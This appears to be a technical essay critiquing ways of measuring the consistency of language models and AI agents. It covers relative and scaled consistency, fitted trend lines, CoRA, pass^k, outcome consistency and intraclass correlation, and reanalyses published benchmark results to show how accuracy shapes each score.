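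This is the same score as "right on every variant", so accuracy limits it in the same way. On film reviews, a BERT model classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly, and got both right in 77.8% of bundles. That is about as inconsistent as a model with those accuracies can be, although Gardner and colleagues call the score reasonably high and suggest that models already handle the task relatively well. If both accuracies came from the same reviews, the model would have to get both versions right in at least 78.0% of bundles (p₁ + p₂ − 1). The actual score is slightly lower only because the first accuracy comes from the full test set, not from the 488 reviews in the bundles.

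This is likely whenever there are only two labels and the edit switches them. A model that gives the same answer before and after the edit is right exactly once. It gets both reviews wrong only if it swaps the labels, which seldom happens. Its errors therefore fall in different bundles, and each error keeps one bundle from being fully correct.

Bundle size also matters. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, each bundle contained the original question and, on average, almost five edited versions. A RoBERTa model answered 86.1% of the originals and 71.1% of the edited questions correctly, and got everything right in 59.0% of bundles. If its errors had been independent, that last figure would have been roughly 17%. The BoolQ result is therefore far above what accuracy alone would predict, while the 77.8% on film reviews is slightly below the prediction for that test.

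### Count the ways to reach each score

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes relative consistency, which measures where a model's consistency score falls among all the scores an equally accurate model could get. Suppose a test has n pairs of questions, and a model answers a of the 2n questions correctly and gets both questions right in c of the pairs. The calculation has three steps.

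1. Find the possible values of c. The largest is a/2, rounded down, when the right answers fill up as many pairs as they can. The smallest is the floor that accuracy sets, here a − n, or zero if that is negative.
2. Count the ways to reach each value. There are (n choose c) ways to pick the pairs that are entirely right. The other a − 2c right answers must each go to a different pair, which gives (n − c choose a − 2c) choices, and each can be either member of its pair, which gives another factor of 2ᵃ⁻²ᶜ. Multiplying the three numbers gives the count for c.
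3. Divide each count by the total number of ways to place the right answers, (2n choose a), to get the probability of each value. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for all values up to and including the model's own.

With three pairs and four right answers, there are (6 choose 4) = 15 ways to place the right answers. The model has two errors, so it gets either one or two pairs entirely right. One complete pair can occur in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways, because there are three choices for the complete pair and two for the right answer in each of the others. Two complete pairs can occur in 3 ways, one for each pair that could contain both errors. The probabilities are therefore 80% and 20%. A model with two complete pairs has a relative consistency of 100%. A model with one has the worst possible result for its accuracy but still scores 80%, because relative consistency counts ties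 in the model's favor. Ties matter less on longer tests, where each possible number of complete pairs has a small probability.

Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with two models on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and gets 45 pairs entirely right, and the second has 75% accuracy and gets 55 entirely right. The second is better for most practical purposes, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. The table also includes the two models from the running example, counting the two wordings of each question as a pair.

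| | First model, 100 pairs | Second model, 100 pairs | Small model, 1,000 pairs | Large model, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Right on both | 45% | 55% | 40% | 85% |
| Possible range | 30–65% | 50–75% | 0–50% | 80–90% |
| Average if right answers fall at random | 42.1% | 56.2% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% | about 100% | about 100% |

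### A percentile measures evidence, not size

Relative consistency is a percentile, so it can be very high or very low even when the difference from chance is small. The first model in the table gets about three more pairs right than expected by chance, and the second about one fewer. If the test had 1,000 pairs and the percentages stayed the same, their relative consistencies would be above 99.9% and about 2%. The models would be as consistent as before, but the evidence that they differ from chance would be much stronger.

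For large tests with equally hard wordings, relative consistency has a simple link to error consistency, the form of kappa that corrects correctness agreement for accuracy. If the right answers fall at random, the number of complete pairs has a standard deviation of about √n × p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. A model's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is therefore about √n times its error consistency. In the running example, this is 31.6 × 0.60 = 19 for the small model and 31.6 × 0.44 = 14 for the large one. Any distance above about four gives a relative consistency that rounds to 100%, so both models get the same score. Relative consistency therefore works better as a significance test for error consistency than as a replacement for it.

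The same problem affects Johnson and Marasović's reanalysis of four of Gardner and colleagues' results. They recalculated the results using the average of the accuracies on original and edited questions. The fourth column below shows the average expected by chance, derived from their figures.

| Task | Accuracy | Right on both | Average at random | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing (UD English) | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.5% | about 0% |
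| Cause and effect in a text (ROPES) | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 95.2% |
| Whether a view supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |

The parsing and ROPES models have nearly the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but are at opposite ends of the relative scale. The parsing model is 13 points below chance. The ROPES model is only 1.5 points above chance, and it reaches 97.8% on the relative scale largely because its test has 974 pairs. The PERSPECTRUM model reaches 97.6% with about three more complete pairs than expected.

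Gardner and colleagues had already explained the parser's low score. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase after "talks" modifies "demanded", but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it modifies "talks". The parser seems to have a fixed preference for each group of words and almost never changes its analysis when the ending changes. It fails the pairs because it keeps giving the same answer, which makes it very consistent in the everyday sense.

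The MC-TACO model answered 38.0% of the original questions correctly but got both questions right in only 8.0% of pairs, so for about four in five of the originals it answered correctly, it got the edited question wrong. Johnson and Marasović say that the model has at least generalized well in the few cases it gets right, which seems too generous.

Johnson and Marasović also incorrectly describe a relative consistency of 100% as the highest consistency possible at a model's accuracy. The small model scores about 100% with 400 complete pairs, but it could have had 500. The mistake affects their reading of a 2021 study by Dua and colleagues, who trained T5 on ROPES with several objectives. Adding one of these, contrastive estimation, raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency stayed at 100%, so Johnson and Marasović conclude that the new objective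 improved consistency in the right way, without lowering the model's tendency to be consistent. But consistency's lead over chance fell from 8.9 points to 6.0, and error consistency fell from about 0.40 to 0.34. Relative consistency couldn't reflect this fall because it was already at its maximum.

In the middle of the scale, small changes in accuracy have large effects on relative consistency. Adding contrastive estimation to the training of another model, UnifiedQA-v2, lowered its accuracy by half a point and left its consistency on one kind of edit at 42.86%, but its relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%.

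### Questions that are not equally hard

Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that relative consistency assumes every question is equally hard. If difficulty varies from pair to pair, right answers cluster in the easy pairs and the score is too high. In the earlier example, half the test is easy (90% right) and half is hard (10% right). A model with otherwise unrelated answers would get about 410 of 1,000 pairs entirely right instead of 250, and its relative consistency would be 100%.

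Differences in accuracy within pairs have the opposite effect. The MC-TACO model answered 38.0% of the original questions and 14.0% of the edited ones correctly, so the expected share of complete pairs is 5.3% rather than 6.7%. Its relative consistency is therefore too low.

Relative consistency also depends on the kind of edit. Johnson and Marasović tested UnifiedQA-v2 on CondaQA, a reading test about negation in which each original question has three edited versions. With its standard training, the model answered about 66% to 67% of the questions correctly in each kind of pair. Its relative consistency was 100% for paraphrases, 17% when the edit changed what was negated, and 10% when the edit removed the negation. When a model overlooks an edit, it repeats its answer, which raises its score on paraphrases and lowers it on contrast sets. Relative consistency is therefore comparable only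 between models evaluated on the same test.

### Scale between the floor and the ceiling

A simpler measure gives a model's position between the lowest and highest possible scores:

scaled consistency = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The small model gets 40% of pairs entirely right, out of a possible range of 0 to 50%, so it scores 80%. The large model gets 85% entirely right, out of a possible range of 80% to 90%, so it scores 50%. Unlike relative consistency, this measure doesn't change when the test gets longer, and it needs no assumption about how hard the questions are.

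Comparing models by scaled consistency relies on the floor being a sensible zero for every model. But a model can reach the floor only if its errors never coincide, and unrelated errors coincide less often when they are rare. For accuracies of at least 50%, a model with unrelated answers has a scaled consistency of 1 − p, which is 50% for a model as accurate as the small one and 10% for a model as accurate as the large one. Part of the small model's lead therefore comes from its lower accuracy. Setting the zero at the chance level instead gives the two models' error consistencies again, 0.60 and 0.44.

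Johnson and Marasović considered scaling but preferred a percentile because it shows whether a model is above or below chance. The sign of error consistency also shows this, and its magnitude gives the size of the difference.

### Fit a line through many models

Instead of calculating what an equally accurate model would do by chance, researchers can estimate it from real models. Research on image classifiers provides the method. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers on standard pictures and on pictures from other sources. Classifiers that did better on the first usually did better on the second, so a high score on the new pictures didn't show that a classifier coped unusually well with change. They fitted a line to 78 ordinary classifiers and defined effective robustness as

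accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy that the line predicts from the standard pictures.

The same formula works for consistency if a model's consistency replaces its accuracy on the new pictures. Taori and colleagues measured something close to this, using sets of neighboring video frames that look almost identical to people. They compared a classifier's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst frame nearby, so a classifier was counted as right on a set only if it was right on every frame. On one video set, classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the ones based on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training. They were steadier mostly because they had lost accuracy on the easy frames. A positive residual therefore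 doesn't show by itself that a model has improved, and Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting the change in the raw score.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, fitted such a line for language models. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six tests and asked each question 24 times, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt and the sampling temperature. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring consistency, since it seems to improve with accuracy.

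The 92.4% doesn't quite support this. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest test to 97% on the easiest, so the line mostly reflects differences between tests. It is much less informative about how two models compare on the same test, and a difference between models can matter a lot to users even if it adds little to the total variance.

The residual also depends on the shape of the line and on which models it is fitted to. FinQA, one of the table-reading tests that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite, has accuracy and robustness scores for 14 models. The correlation between the two scores is −0.11 across all 14 models, but 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest accuracy (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). The test measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly robust. Mistral 7B is 2 points below the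 line fitted to all 14 models, but 4 points above the line fitted without Llama. Lunardi and colleagues found a U-shaped pattern between accuracy and consistency, which would cause the same problem because no straight line fits both arms of a U.

The choice of accuracy score also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots the same kind of result against accuracy on two standard picture sets, ImageNet and YFCC, because earlier work had relied on only one. For language models, average accuracy over all wordings is usually a safer choice than accuracy on the original wording, which a model may have seen in training.

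A fitted line can show which models depart from the trend, but not whether models in general become more consistent as they improve. If they do, that trend becomes part of the line and disappears from the residuals. The method also needs many models, because a line fitted to only the two in the running example would pass through both and leave no residuals.

### Match real models on accuracy

The most direct comparison uses two models with the same accuracy on the same questions. Their scores then have the same floor and ceiling, and the comparison doesn't require assuming a chance model or the shape of a line. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, a larger and a smaller open model from OpenAI, both had about 94% accuracy, within a point of each other. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the larger model gave the same answer in all 24 versions on 78% of questions, and the smaller one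 on 56%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions, so it is good evidence that equally accurate models can differ in consistency.

Larger models aren't always more consistent, though. *SCORE* (2025) compared Llama-3 70B with Llama-3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The larger model was 1.6 points more accurate but 1.7 points less consistent. The two come from different releases, so the result may reflect differences in training as well as size.

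Matching models on accuracy only works if accuracy and consistency are measured on the same questions. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote 163 pairs of sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. In some pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns using it. In the rest, one makes a sexist claim and the other a respectful one. Two simple classifiers both had an accuracy of 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of the pairs entirely right and the other 52.8%. But the accuracies cover 416 sentences, 90 of which belong to no pair. If the second classifier had got 16 more of those 90 right than the first, it would have had 16 fewer right answers within the pairs. The fewest pairs it could have got entirely right would then have been 16 lower, or 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap.

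When no two finished models match in accuracy, researchers can use checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. An early checkpoint of the large invented model might answer 50% of questions correctly in each wording. If it got more than 400 questions right in both wordings, it would be more consistent than the small model at the same accuracy. This assumes that a partly trained large model can stand in for a finished one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) tracks effective robustness during training because it may change, and consistency may change too.

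Researchers can also match individual answers instead of whole models. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026), models could think about a factual question in other languages before answering in the original one. This made them more accurate and more consistent across languages. To see whether the gain in accuracy explained the gain in consistency, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They then calculated how consistent the new method would be if it kept the old method's consistency within each group and only the proportions of the groups changed. When the models answered through a fixed set of languages and took a vote, their actual consistency was 6 points higher than this estimate.

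In the running example, the calculation predicts answer agreement of 85% + 5% × 50% = 87.5% for the large model if it repeats its mistakes as often as the small one. Its actual agreement is 87%, so the change in accuracy groups explains all of its lead over the small model.

However, this calculation removes more than accuracy. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate on each of two wordings, but one is right on both wordings for 80% of questions and the other for 90%. The second is more consistent, but the calculation treats its advantage as a difference in accuracy. When each question has one right answer, agreement within the groups can differ only for pairs of wrong answers, unless the model that judges whether answers match makes mistakes. The 6 points that Diskind and colleagues found may therefore come largely from repeated mistakes. That would make sense, because a vote among the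 same languages will often produce the same wrong answer whatever language the question is in.

### Scores that combine accuracy and consistency

Some recent measures combine accuracy and consistency into one number. This can help someone choose a model when they want both, but it can't show whether models differ in consistency for reasons other than accuracy.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, lower a model's accuracy if its right answers don't survive changes to the options. They call the result CoRA, for consistency-rebalanced accuracy:

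consistency index = 1 − (accuracy − share right on every variant);

CoRA = accuracy × consistency index.

Each model answered 26 variants of every question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The variants reordered, removed or replaced the answer options.

| | Accuracy | Right on every variant | Consistency index | CoRA | Share of accuracy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 86% |
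| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 42% |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 24% |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 29% |

CoRA exposes a real weakness in MedLlama3, which is only 11 points less accurate than GPT-4o but rarely gets every variant right. The consistency index is misleading for weak models, though. It subtracts a gap that can't be larger than the accuracy, so a model with 10% accuracy scores at least 0.90 even if it never gets every variant right. This is why BioMistral has a higher index than BioMedical Llama3, although a smaller share of its accuracy survives. (The last column is the second divided by the first, and isn't part of CoRA.)

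A later framework from the same team, *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2026), plots a consistency-accuracy curve. For each threshold from 0 to 100%, the curve gives the share of questions on which the model gets at least that percentage of variants right. The curve can rank models differently from average accuracy. On MedQA with ten orders of the options, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was right 65.9% of the time and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 56.8%. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in all ten orders on 39.0% of questions, compared with 33.2% for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. A hospital that needs correct answers in every format might reasonably prefer Llama-3-8B-Instruct despite its lower average accuracy.

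The CORE index, which summarizes the curve in one number, loses this information. It multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how close the curve is to a flat line at 100%. The area equals the average accuracy, apart from rounding, because each question adds the share of its variants that the model answered correctly. The small invented model answers 60% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 40% in both, and these average to its accuracy, 50%. Closeness to a flat line at 100% also depends mainly on the curve's average height, so CORE is close to the square of accuracy. On three of the four benchmarks that Cavalin and colleagues used, every model's CORE is within about 0.02 of that square, and on the fourth the largest difference is about 0.09. CORE therefore ranks Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B well ahead, at 0.424 to 0.318.

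Both the curve and CoRA count only right answers, so a model that always makes the same mistake on a question gets the same result as one that makes a different mistake each time, even though only the first is consistent.

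## Measure consistency over repeated runs

A repeated run gives the model exactly the same task, without the change in wording that a paraphrase introduces, so any difference in the result comes from the system or its surroundings. Researchers use repeated runs mainly to test agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database.

### Why identical runs differ

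A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Setting the temperature to zero makes it pick the most likely word every time, but its output can still vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues list the remaining causes, such as rounding errors that depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. That order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

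*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds causes of variation between runs that lie outside the model. A search service may respond slowly or refuse a request, a time limit may cut off some runs, and the marking program may accept an answer in one run and reject the same answer in another. A consistency score therefore describes the agent together with its tools and marking program.

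### Any success or every success

With k runs of each task, pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

When a task has more than k runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For a task with three successes in five runs, pass^2 is 30%, because three of the ten possible pairs contain only successes. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would give 36%, which is too high. The score on a whole test is the average of the estimates for each task.

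Accuracy limits both measures. At a mean accuracy of a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a, and pass@k lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. Of the two kinds of agent with 60% accuracy described earlier, the one that always solves the same tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 60%. The one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass@5 of 99.0% and a pass^5 of 7.8%.

The gap between the two measures is a common sign of inconsistency, but it also shrinks as accuracy rises. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, the gap over five runs is 91 points at 60% accuracy, 41 points at 90% and 5 points at 99%. In the running example, treating the two wordings as two runs gives the small model a pass@2 of 60% and a pass^2 of 40%, a gap of 20 points. The large model gets 95% and 85%, a gap of 10 points.

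*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k over all recorded runs as a direct measure of reliability. That suits someone who needs an agent to succeed every time. But like "right on every variant", pass^k is an accuracy score, so an agent that fails a task on every run scores zero despite being consistent.

### A formula that counted unanimous tasks

Outcome consistency, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues proposed, gives credit for repeated failure as well as repeated success. They also wanted it to be independent of accuracy. Their February 2026 preprint scored each task as

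1 − (sample variance of the results) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is now the share of the K runs that succeeded and each result is 1 or 0. The denominator was meant to be the largest variance possible at that success rate, so that dividing by it would leave only inconsistency.

This can't work for pass/fail results, because the success rate alone determines their variance. With K runs and a success rate of p, the sample variance is always K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p), so dividing it by p(1 − p) gives K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed results. With five runs that ratio is 1.25, and the task scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Princeton University's *Methodology* page states that the calculation clipped scores to the range from 0 to 1, so tasks with mixed results scored 0, while tasks on which all runs agreed scored 1. The overall score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which equals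 one minus the gap between pass@5 and pass^5.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* sets out this algebra and acknowledges the mistake, which four readers had reported independently. The earlier scores fit this explanation, since the customer-service test had 26 tasks and all 13 outcome scores in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are multiples of 1/26, from 8/26 (0.31) to 20/26 (0.77).

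The share of unanimous tasks is a valid but coarse measure. It does not distinguish four successes in five runs from three in five, and it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, since each extra run is another chance for a result that differs from the rest. It also depends on accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets unanimous results on 59% of tasks over five runs, while one with a 60% chance does so on 9%.

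The final version of the paper averages (2p − 1)² over tasks instead. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. On Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, the model scored 0.423 under the old formula because all runs agreed on 11 of 26 tasks. The same runs would score between 0.45 and 0.63 under the new formula.

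Princeton University describes the fix as a change of variance estimator, from one that divides by K − 1 to one that divides by K. That change alone would have left every mixed task at zero, because the ratio would have become exactly 1. The smooth scale also needs a new denominator of 0.25, the largest variance that any pass/fail task can have:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

The old denominator was meant to remove the effect of accuracy from the score, but the new one is the same for every task, so it can't do this. The paper's appendix still says the score is normalized by the maximum variance "at a given accuracy level", which doesn't match the new formula.

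### What the corrected score owes to accuracy

The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. An agent with mean accuracy a therefore can't score below (2a − 1)² for consistency. This floor is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. It is also 0.64 at 10%, because an agent that nearly always fails gives nearly uniform results.

In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had designed their metrics so that accuracy gains wouldn't automatically bring reliability gains. The corrected outcome score doesn't meet that aim, because accuracy gains raise the lowest score an agent can get when its accuracy is above 50% and reduce it when its accuracy is below 50%.

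Outcome consistency equals kappa when agreement means that two runs are both right or both wrong, and chance agreement is fixed at 50% whatever the agent's accuracy. Two runs of a task agree in this sense with probability p² + (1 − p)². With a 50% baseline, kappa is twice this probability minus one, which equals (2p − 1)², the outcome consistency score.

Luck raises the score too when there are few runs. If p is the agent's true chance of success on a task, the expected score over K runs is

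(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

An agent that flips a coin on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Computing (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes this excess on average. Without this correction, scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

### Intraclass correlation

Medical and psychological researchers have long used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure how repeatable a test is. Mustahsan and colleagues apply it to agents. It is the share of the variance in success that lies between tasks, not between runs of one task:

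ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

An ICC of 1 means the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. An ICC of 0 means it has the same chance of success on every task, so knowing which task it faces doesn't help predict the result.

For pass/fail results, the total variance is a(1 − a), so the variance within tasks is a(1 − a)(1 − ICC). Outcome consistency is one minus four times the variance within tasks, which gives

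outcome consistency = 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − ICC).

Since 4a(1 − a) is the distance from the floor to 1, this rearranges to

ICC = (outcome consistency − floor) / (1 − floor).

ICC is therefore outcome consistency adjusted for accuracy. The table shows the measures for the two agents with 60% accuracy and for a third agent with a 90% chance of success on every task.

| | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task | 90% chance on every task |
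|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unanimous tasks, five runs | 1 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency, five runs | 1 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Outcome consistency without luck | 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| ICC without luck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the measures distinguish between the two agents with 60% accuracy. When agents have equal accuracy, outcome consistency and ICC always rank them in the same order, because outcome consistency then depends only on the ICC in the formula that links them. When accuracy differs, the two rankings can disagree. It is as impossible to predict where the third agent will fail as where the second will, and only the ICC scores the two alike.

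In the running example, outcome consistency without luck is 0.60 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one, while their ICCs are 0.60 and 0.44. These ICCs equal the error consistencies calculated earlier, because ICC is error consistency between two runs of the same agent. The two models' odds ratios, by contrast, were almost equal.

Like error consistency, ICC is unstable near perfect accuracy. Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks five times each and fails five of the 500 attempts. Its ICC is 1 if all five failures fall on one task, but about 0 after removing luck if they fall on five different tasks. Outcome consistency only drops from 1 to 0.97 between the two cases. ICC is just as unstable near zero accuracy, where a few lucky successes determine its value.

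ICC also depends on the test. Like error consistency, it rises when the tasks vary more in difficulty, so two agents' ICCs are comparable only if both ran the same tasks.

### What the study of 15 models found

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks after leaving out those with known errors. The protocol is five runs per task, at a temperature of zero where the model allows it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents that need a higher temperature to perform best may be less reliable than these results suggest.

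They conclude that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run, and that consistency has improved much less than accuracy. They report that smaller models often equal or beat larger ones on consistency. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were more reliable overall but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

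The floor offers another explanation for some of the small models' scores: they fail the same tasks every time. The next table uses scores from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and from its τ-bench pages for Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* entries. The floors and ICCs follow from the formulas above, without a correction for luck. (The GAIA row for Claude 3 Haiku is the one that fits the model's average over both benchmarks.)

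| | Accuracy | Floor | Outcome consistency | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GAIA: agent with the highest ICC | 68.5% | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GAIA: most accurate agent | 79.2% | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
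| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84) with agents that solve five or six times as many tasks. The floor accounts for more than half of its score. Its ICC is well below those of the other agents with that score, so we can infer little from the tie about how predictable it is on the tasks it can sometimes solve.

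The floor accounts for most, but not all, of the lead that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, has over the much stronger GPT-5.5. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku leads by 0.24 on outcome consistency and by 0.07 on ICC. GPT-5.5 has one of the three lowest scores on both measures.

Across all 15 agents on GAIA, those with accuracy above 50% have an average outcome consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for those below 50%. Their average ICCs, which adjust for accuracy, are 0.74 and 0.64. The adjustment slightly widens the stronger agents' lead, so the unadjusted score somewhat understates how much more consistent they are. The lead is still modest compared with the difference in accuracy, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' broader conclusion.

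The τ-bench ranking is much less secure. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 on outcome consistency but loses to it on ICC. All three models' accuracies fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes out of 78 attempts, and no number of successes in the 130 attempts of five runs gives that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. Differences of one or two tasks could easily reverse in a repeat of the test.

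The floor may also explain why Rabanser and colleagues found in their preprint that consistency on GAIA usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. They had expected agents to be least consistent on medium-difficulty tasks, because agents should reliably solve the easy ones and reliably fail the hard ones. As tasks get harder, the floor rises for an agent whose accuracy is below 50% at every difficulty level and falls for one whose accuracy stays above 50%. Rabanser and colleagues give part of this explanation themselves, suggesting that some models look more consistent on hard tasks because they keep failing them.

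### Sixty-four runs per question

Mustahsan and colleagues collected far more runs per question, so luck affects their results less. They ran most models 64 times on each question, using GAIA and a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents. Another model judged the answers, and runs that timed out counted as wrong. The table compares two models with web search. The outcome consistencies are calculated from the published accuracies and ICCs.

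| | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Outcome consistency, GPT-4o | Outcome consistency, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 77.3% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

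On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o scores much higher than GPT-5 on outcome consistency because it almost always fails, but much lower on ICC because its rare successes are scattered across questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is more accurate but less consistent by both measures, which is better evidence that a stronger model can be more erratic.

Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 to mean that results from a single run on the hardest questions are "essentially unreliable". Whether a single run is reliable enough depends on what a reader wants to know. With 26 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy varies by chance by about 4 percentage points from run to run, compared with about 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's accuracy is therefore steadier in absolute terms, although 4 points is large relative to its average of 6.6%.

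They also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if ICC improves too, which would make GPT-5's lead on FRAMES suspect. But after 64 runs of 50 questions, random variation between runs adds only about half a point of error to GPT-5's accuracy. The main uncertainty is whether the 50 questions represent the full test, and ICC doesn't show whether they do. When ICC falls, users should expect more variable results, but they have no reason to doubt that average accuracy rose.

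Their estimates of ICC fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.65 with two runs per question and 0.56 with 64. On the hardest, it fell from 0.43 to 0.30. They recommend 8 to 16 runs for the easier levels and at least 32 for the hardest. So many runs are needed largely because their formula measures the variance between tasks by the spread of the tasks' observed success rates, and with few runs, chance adds to that spread. Subtracting the amount expected from chance (the variance within tasks divided by the number of runs) lowers the two-run estimate on the easiest questions to 0.57, close to the result from 64 runs. On the hardest questions, the same correction gives about 0.20, compared with 0.30 from 64 runs, so two runs are still too few there.

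Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, adding tasks improves an estimate of average accuracy more than repeating them does. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. But measuring consistency requires at least two runs of each task, and more if the agent's success rate is close to 0 or 1.

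### Different answers, paths and costs

Researchers at Princeton University introduced outcome consistency to test whether an agent gives the same final response every time. The formula uses only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers scores a perfect 1. ICC also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers.

Outcome consistency can be high even when a model's answers differ, as one of Rabanser and colleagues' own examples shows. In 2024, a New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different incorrect answers to the same question. If all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot's outcome consistency on that question was 1, yet Rabanser and colleagues argue that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem before release. Measuring answer agreement would have revealed the inconsistency, and measuring accuracy would have revealed the errors.

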